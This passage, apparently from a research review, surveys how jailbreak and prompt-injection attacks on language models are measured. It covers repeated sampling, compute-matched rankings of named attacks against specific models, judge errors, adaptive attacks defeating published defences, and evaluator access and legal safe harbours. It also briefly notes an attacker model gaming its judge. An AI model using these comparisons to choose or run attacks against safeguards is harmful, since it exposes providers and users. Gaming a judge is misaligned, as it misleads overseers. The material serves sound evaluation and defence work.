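| 1% for every request | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 2% for half of the requests, zero for the rest | 1% | 9.1% | 43% |
| 10% for a tenth of the requests, zero for the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |

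A single attempt per request can't distinguish these cases. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 answers per request from Llama 2 at different temperatures. The average success rate of one answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

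Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this variation between requests to predict the effect of a large number of attempts from a smaller test. They assume that the chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If $S(n)$ is the share of requests that succeed within $n$ attempts, then for large $n$ and $N$

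$$S(N) \approx 1 - \big(1 - S(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ comes from the test results and is small when many requests have almost no chance of success. Suppose that 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4. The formula predicts that $1 - 0.4 \times 0.1^{0.4} \approx 84\%$ of requests will succeed within 1,000 attempts. If all requests were equally hard, 99.99% would succeed.

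In their experiments, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by less than two percentage points on average, while a simpler method was off by 12. They also found that one attack can do better than another with one attempt but worse with 15. Their formula treats attempts on the same request as independent, so it may underestimate an attacker who learns from each answer and will overestimate one whose account the provider closes.

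Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a new attack should have to beat simply repeating the request, because repetition is so effective. They sent 160 unaltered requests from an earlier study to Llama 2 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is approximate. Many of the 160 requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so the 83% is weak evidence of how dangerous the model was.

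Repeating a finished attack can also show how reliable it is. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes running each attack many times and reporting the share of runs that succeed. A prompt that works 90 times in 100 is more useful to other attackers than one that worked once by luck.

### Equal numbers of calls

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks under the same limit on calls to the target. It tested them on five target models, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. Each attack could make up to 100 calls per request, and refusals counted toward the limit. A run stopped once the judge, a safety classifier called Llama Guard 4, labeled an answer a success. All the guided searches used the same small attacker model.

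The table gives averages over the five targets for seven of the attacks.

| Attack | Kind | Success rate | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | Guided search | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| CodeAttack | Eight fixed templates | 90.7% | at most 8 |
| CipherChat | Five fixed templates | 88.5% | at most 5 |
| Best-of-N | Repeated sampling | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| TAP | Guided search | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| PAIR | Guided search | 60.8% | 47.8 |
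| AutoDAN | Guided search | 27.7% | 80.4 |

The ranking depended on the number of calls. On the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96% to 91.5% after 100. The later gap was only nine of 200 requests and could be due to chance, but TAP's early lead had clearly disappeared.

Simple methods did well in this test. Best-of-N, which uses no attacker model, beat every guided search except ReNeLLM. ReNeLLM needs few calls to the target partly because it first rewrites and screens its prompts, which takes many calls to other models. It could rank lower if those calls were also counted.

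A second test, on newer models, used 100 requests from another collection, a limit of 20 calls and a different judge. It included ReCode, a new attack the same researchers built by combining parts of earlier ones.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| CodeAttack | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |
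| ReCode | 85% | 80% | 46% |

The simple methods did much worse here, though the smaller budget and the change of judge may explain part of the drop. Among the older attacks, TAP did best on GPT-5 and Claude, while ReNeLLM did best on Gemini. An operator therefore can't assume that the top attack in a published ranking is the strongest against their own model.

Counting calls leaves out the length of each prompt and the work people put into writing the templates. It also treats a refusal the same as any other answer, although a refused request is more likely to get the attacker's account closed. All the attacks used single prompts, so the results don't cover long conversations.

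### Errors in judging

A judge can miss a harmful answer or count a harmless one as a success. Let $\alpha$ now stand for the true success rate, $t$ for the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ for the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For one attempt per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected reported rate as

$$t\,\alpha + f\,(1 - \alpha).$$

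In one of their examples, attacks on two models both succeed half of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. Because its errors differ between the models, the measured success rate is 60% for one ($t = 0.9$, $f = 0.3$) and 46% for the other ($t = 0.76$, $f = 0.16$). Knowing the judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to compare two models.

Repeated attempts make false successes more serious. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successes, and these errors are independent. After 100 attempts per request, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to have failed on 63% of requests.

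In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested seven small open models with 250 prompts each. Their main judge was a language model that labelled each answer as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. They also used a simpler program that looked for standard refusal phrases and counted most other answers as successful attacks.

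| Model | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only | Phrase-matching program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62.0% | 8.8% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8% | 1.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | 1.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | 26.0% | 2.0% | 18.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 20.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4% | 0.4% | 40.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.2% | 1.6% | 16.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B looks like the most vulnerable model in the last column and the least vulnerable in the middle one. Much of this discrepancy arose because the program recognised refusals only if they used straight apostrophes. 49 of this model's refusals had curly ones, and the program counted them as successful attacks. Without them, the model's rate would fall from 40.8% to about 21%.

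The main judge, Phi-4-14B, isn't a reliable standard either. It was also one of the seven models under test. It was given only the first 500 characters of each answer, and nobody had properly checked its labels against human ones. In a preliminary check, a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did. After seeing the results, Niloy and Rahaman decided to count partly harmful answers, which raises the overall rate from 2.6% to 29.1%.

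A judge's results also depend on the information it receives. Hong and colleagues gave HarmBench's judge the same saved answers from one attack twice, once with the original harmful request and once with the attacker's rewritten version. The judge classified between 3% and 18% of the answers as harmful with the original request, and between 83% and 94% with the rewritten one. Another judge, which received only the answers, classified between 27% and 61% as harmful. The researchers had no human labels to show which judgments were most accurate.

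A guided search can also learn to exploit the judge. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker model raised its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed little about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their reported successes by hand.

### Harm that an attack doesn't cause

Some models answer harmful requests without any attack. Hong and colleagues separate this from the effect of the attack by comparing each model's answers to the same 100 requests before and after an attack rewrote them. The rate of harmful answers after the attack equals the rate before it, plus the share of requests whose answers changed from safe to harmful, minus the share whose answers changed from harmful to safe. The table gives averages over 16 black-box attacks, with small discrepancies due to rounding and missing labels.

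| Model | Harmful before | Turned harmful | Turned safe | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 4.7% | 0% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 31.7% | 4.8% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 35.9% | 5.9% | 44.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.2% | 8.7% | 38.9% | 24.8% |

Ministral-8B answered over half of the harmful requests when users asked directly, even though it looks safer than GPT-4.1 in the last column. Attacks often made it less harmful, in some cases because the small model couldn't understand the rewritten request. A more capable version might understand these requests and answer them.

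The 100 requests included 50 that models often answered without an attack and 50 that they rarely answered. The percentages are useful for comparing models on these requests, but they don't estimate how often each model would give harmful answers to ordinary users.

A defence can also lower the success rate by making the model less useful. In the same study, a simple filter on the answers of six commercial models reduced the average success rate from 26.5% to 2.7%, but it also lowered the models' accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 61 percentage points.

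### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates close to zero in their original tests. Those tests had used fixed lists of known attacks, or general search methods that nobody had adapted to the defence. Adaptive attacks had already exposed the same problem in image classifiers.

Of the 12 defences, some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some use a separate model to detect attacks, and some rely on a secret that the attacker isn't supposed to know. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods most likely to succeed from four options: gradient attacks, reinforcement learning (training the attacker model on the scores of its earlier attempts), guided search and human testing.

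Most of the defences failed over 90% of the time. Training on known attacks had reduced the attacks' success rate against one model, MetaSecAlign, to 2% on a fixed test, but guided search succeeded 96% of the time. Another trained defence, Circuit Breakers, failed on every request. The prompt-injection tests used 80 tasks in which an AI agent handles things like email and calendars, with up to 800 queries per task. The table shows some results for two underlying models.

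| Model and defence | Useful tasks completed | Fixed attack | Guided search | Median queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini, none | 72% | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini, PIGuard | 54% | 0% | 49% | 82 |

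The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it couldn't show whether a defence helped. PIGuard, a detector, made attacks harder, but on Gemini it also nearly halved the number of useful tasks the agent completed. Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text in a prompt, made almost no difference on Gemini.

The tests of MELON also measured how much an attacker gains from knowing how the defence works. MELON runs the agent a second time on a different task and checks whether it takes the same actions. On one model, guided search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker had its description and code. Keeping the defence secret therefore gave some protection but did not make it reliable.

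These attackers had more access than most users. Guided search used the detectors' confidence scores, and reinforcement learning used the target's token probabilities. Nasr and colleagues also left out defences that make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their tasks, attacks on these defences were bound to fail because an injected instruction couldn't change the plan. These defences suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do. The results show that a near-zero success rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of security, but they don't show that every defence fails.

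### Human testers and automated attacks

The same researchers also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and over 500 participants, who could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded. Participants beat every challenge. Guided search had also been tried on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. It succeeded on 69% of them, while at least one participant succeeded on all of them.

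This comparison is between a crowd of people and a single run of the search program. Of the three people who attempted all 29 combinations, the best succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The researchers expect that several runs would improve the search's performance considerably, because its results varied a great deal between runs.

Counting a challenge as beaten after one success also hides some of a defence's effect. In one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% succeeded with the MELON defence, but the crowd could still make enough submissions to succeed.

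Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had found a larger advantage for people. (Nathaniel Li is not the Li who led the work on Blacklight.) They gave experienced testers a chat window and 30 minutes per request, and up to three testers tried each request independently. Two reviewers and a language model checked the successes. On three open defences, the testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the share of requests on which at least one of six automated attacks worked.

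Two of the six automated attacks were white-box attacks, which used the model's parameters, and people with only a chat window did better than both. But the testers could hold a conversation, while the programs had to succeed with a single prompt. About 92% of the testers' successes on HarmBench took more than one turn, so some of their advantage may have come from the conversation rather than from human skill.

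CYGNET, a closed defence, resisted automated attacks better than a related open one, but human testers broke CYGNET more often, on 70.4% of requests. An operator who relied only on automated results might have chosen the defence that people found easier to break.

### What system cards report

Developers publish some of their own test results in system cards, which accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gave the success rate of prompt injections for different products, numbers of attempts and safeguards. According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

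If every attack had the same 17.8% chance on each independent attempt, over 98% would have succeeded within 20 attempts. The actual rate was much lower even after 200, which suggests that attacks almost always failed in some scenarios. If the card had given only the first-attempt rate, readers could not have told how much persistence helps.

The summaries of later cards by the same company describe some results in words. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported what it called the best result yet on an outside test of prompt injection by the company Gray Swan. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) stated that the company had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. It also said that Anthropic had chosen a wider safety margin for cybersecurity requests, so the safeguards would block some harmless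 ones.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) also reported no such evidence for that model. Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the additional safeguards that protect the released product. The model refused malicious requests less often than the others in the comparison, but it matched or beat its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt-injection test in the card. Testing without safeguards helps show what the model itself will do, but it may overstate how often an attack on the released product would work.

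Fable and Mythos use the same underlying model, but an attack's success rate against one may not apply to the other. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The accompanying system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, covers harmful requests and prompt injection in separate chapters, so readers need to check which kind of attack a figure describes.

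A report that testers found no serious jailbreak is informative only if readers know how hard the testers looked. If none of 200 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1.5% per attempt, because about one in 20 such tests would produce no successes at that rate. An attacker would then have an even chance of succeeding within 46 attempts.

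## What an outside evaluator can establish without inside access

Companies write the system cards for their own models, so governments and customers also want independent tests. Outside evaluators include government institutes, university groups and specialist organisations such as Apollo Research. Most of them can only send queries to a model and read its answers, much like an attacker. This makes their attacks realistic, but finding a single failure, which is all an attacker needs, is not enough for an audit. Auditors have to judge how likely and how serious failures are, often within a few days.

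### The argument for more access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make the best-known case for giving auditors more than an attacker would have. (Three of the 21 authors worked at Apollo, which tests models for developers.) Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Laws and policies rely on audits to show how much harm an AI system could do.
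2. Queries alone are a poor basis for that judgement.
3. Auditors find more when they can also study the model's internals and how the company built it.
4. Companies can provide this access without much risk of leaks.
5. Where an audit needs to be rigorous, the auditor should therefore get more than black-box access.

New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Casper and colleagues argue that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it may persuade regulators to trust a system that nobody has examined properly.

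Queries are a poor basis for an audit because there are far too many possible inputs to try, so the result depends on which ones the auditor chooses. A company that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to those and leave the underlying flaw in place. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because a language model's explanation often doesn't match the process that produced its answer.

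The evidence that inside access reveals more is strong for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. A small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of a model's safety training, so an auditor who can fine-tune may find dangerous knowledge that the model's refusals had hidden. The evidence is weaker for attacks on language models. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on these models are competitive with white-box attacks, but argue that white-box attacks are still worth running because they find different failures, such as those triggered by prompts that look like gibberish.

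Casper and colleagues illustrate interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, with a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. An auditor who can only query the chatbot has to collect conversations and look for flattery. With access to the internals, the auditor can check whether the model represents the user's politics at all. If it doesn't, it can't adapt its answers to them. But a chatbot that can recall a user's earlier messages probably does represent the politics expressed in them, and finding that representation wouldn't show that the model uses it to flatter anyone. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability methods are imperfect.

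Some researchers want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to things like training data, source code and the company's own test results. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found images of child abuse that others had overlooked. An auditor would find it very hard to discover those images by querying the finished model.

To limit leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors either run their tests on the company's servers, so that the parameters never leave, or work at its offices under confidentiality agreements. On-site work looks feasible today, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already sends over 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. But Casper and colleagues say that designing a remote interface that is both flexible and secure enough is still an open research problem. Even log-probabilities can leak information, as the extraction of part of OpenAI's models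 showed.

### The case for testing through the interface

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. The paper argues that such access works for any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and shows how the system would behave in practice. It does not settle when an auditor needs more, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than their title suggests.

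Black-box access also requires less trust in the company. An evaluator who is given parameters and documents has to trust that they belong to the model on sale. An ordinary account lets the evaluator test the product itself, including its filters and hidden instructions. Evaluators lose this advantage if the company gives them a special interface, which may run a different version. They could check for this by repeating some queries from ordinary accounts after release.

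An evaluator with the same access as an attacker doesn't have the same chance of finding a failure. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations, an evaluator who runs 10,000 will probably miss it, but a service with ten million conversations a day will produce about ten such answers in that time. Attackers also have months to search, and there are more of them. Inside access can partly make up for the evaluator's lack of time, which is a good reason to give evaluators more access than any single attacker would have.

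### Not knowing what refused

An outsider often can't tell why a chatbot refused a request. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists three possibilities: a filter caught the request, the model itself declined, or the user interface cut off the answer.

The difference matters if one of these later fails. Let $m$ be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and $s$ the share of the remaining ones that a filter stops. The share that gets a harmful answer is

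$$(1-m)(1-s).$$

A service whose model refuses 95% of requests and that has no filter answers 5% of them. A service whose model refuses only half, but that has a filter that stops 90% of the rest, also answers 5%. The two services look the same from outside. If an attacker finds a disguise that gets every request past filters but doesn't affect the model, the first service still answers 5% and the second answers 50%.

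The company can solve this problem without giving the evaluator the parameters. It can switch the filters off for the test, or supply a version of the model without safety training.

### Targets that change

A provider can also change the model or its filters without telling anyone. Longpre and colleagues say researchers need continued access to a fixed version, because otherwise nobody can repeat their tests.

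Suppose 20 of an evaluator's 200 harmful requests succeed in May, but only 8 succeed in June. Chance alone would produce a drop that large about one time in 100. The company may have made the model safer in general, or it may have found the evaluator's prompts in its logs and blocked them. The evaluator can tell which happened by holding back a similar set of requests in May and sending them for the first time in June. If about 10% of the new requests succeed, the company probably blocked only the old ones.

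Outside evaluators sometimes lose access to a model entirely. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* (2026), Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all its customers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, dates the order to three days after Fable 5's launch and links it to a disagreement over a possible jailbreak. After the shutdown, outsiders could no longer check that jailbreak for themselves.

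### Suspended accounts

Companies usually forbid users from attacking their models, and their systems can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

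Official permission to test a model does not guarantee continued access. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* that OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research access grant for this kind of testing. They left out Anthropic's models "for similar reasons".

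Account suspensions affect which models researchers study. Longpre and colleagues found that most of this work dealt with OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax, or with Meta's Llama, which researchers can run on their own computers. A model may have no published successful attacks because its provider closes accounts quickly.

### Legal protection for testers

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend testers' accounts, and would offer an independent appeal if it suspended one. In return, testers would report what they found, usually keep it confidential for 90 days, and avoid harming users. The company alone would not decide whether a tester had acted in good faith.

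To stop criminals from posing as researchers, Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and non-profit organisations approve testers and give them traceable access, so that each organisation is responsible for any misuse. Testers who broke the rules would lose their protection, which covers only lawsuits by the companies. A researcher who gets a model to produce illegal images could still face prosecution.

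The results so far are mixed. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and to academic safety research, although the exact scope remained unclear. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt research on the trustworthiness of AI from section 1201, a law against bypassing digital locks (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). Another federal agency, NTIA, had supported such research. The head of the Copyright Office reasoned that the researchers' problems came from the companies' control of their platforms, not from section 1201 (Law360, *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*).

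The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed this reasoning because it implied that common testing methods don't break that law. But the reasoning did not help researchers whose accounts had been suspended. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise to refrain from legal action, waive some of their terms of service, and support researchers whom others sue over authorised work. It covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. The announcement doesn't mention account suspensions, so the legal half of the 2024 proposal has progressed further than the technical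 half.

### Access in 2025 and 2026

Evaluators who work with a company before release avoid some of these problems, but they often have very little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI gave more help to METR, an independent evaluator. It let METR read a model's written reasoning and told METR that its findings didn't contradict the company's own, though METR had to take the company's word for that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access as often limited to queries and dependent on the developer's discretion.

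The US government appears to get more access. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI had completed over 40 evaluations, and developers often supplied models with weakened safeguards or none. Charnock and colleagues would still class this as black-box access because the evaluator sees only outputs, but it is much more than a customer gets. It is unclear from the announcement whether CAISI can also study the models' internals.

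An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed US agencies to design a voluntary framework for access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities. The government could have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. The order doesn't specify how deep the access should be, and it rules out using the framework to create a licensing requirement. The administration finalised the framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

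Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which for most evaluations means at least 20 business days. The American maximum of 30 calendar days is about 21 business days, close to the European minimum. Both are several times longer than the week that evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A disadvantage of a longer test is that the company may change the model before release.

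The Code doesn't define appropriate access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. Queries and basic information would be enough for a minor update. A much more capable model would require limited access to internals, such as log-probabilities and fine-tuning. They would reserve full access for the largest advances, or for cases where the release decision depends on the result.

### What each kind of access can support

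Log-probabilities show how much a little extra access can add. Suppose that a particular harmful answer is ten tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.3. The probability of the whole answer is

$$0.3^{10} \approx 0.0000059,$$

or about one in 169,000. An evaluator who can only sample answers would need about 117,000 attempts for an even chance of seeing it. If the interface reports the probability of any text the evaluator supplies, one query is enough. The evaluator has to think of the answer first, however, and the calculation leaves out other wordings that would be just as harmful.

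| Access | What it can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary account | That users can get a harmful answer, and how often the tested attacks work on the current product | Which component refused, and what the model could do without safeguards |
| Queries with safeguards switched off | How much the safeguards contribute, and more of what the model can do | Abilities that the evaluator's prompts failed to bring out |
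| Log-probabilities and fine-tuning | The probability of rare answers, and abilities that a little training brings back | Whether ordinary users could reach those abilities |
| Full parameters | Whether attacks that use gradients or alter the model's internals succeed | Whether a better attack exists, and how the whole product behaves |
| Training data and internal test results | Whether the company's evidence supports its claims, and where some faults came from | Faults that the company never tested for or recorded |

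How much access an evaluator needs depends on the claim being tested. If a company says that its filters stop customers from getting help with a cyberattack, an evaluator with an ordinary account can prove it wrong with one example. If the company says that the model lacks the knowledge to help, a refusal is almost no evidence, and the evaluator needs at least a version without safeguards. To test a claim that the model would be safe even if stolen, the evaluator has to be able to fine-tune it, because a thief could do so.

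Casper and colleagues want every auditor to state what access they had and which methods they used. Auditors should also report the exact version they tested and which safeguards were on, so that readers can tell whether the result applies to the product they use.
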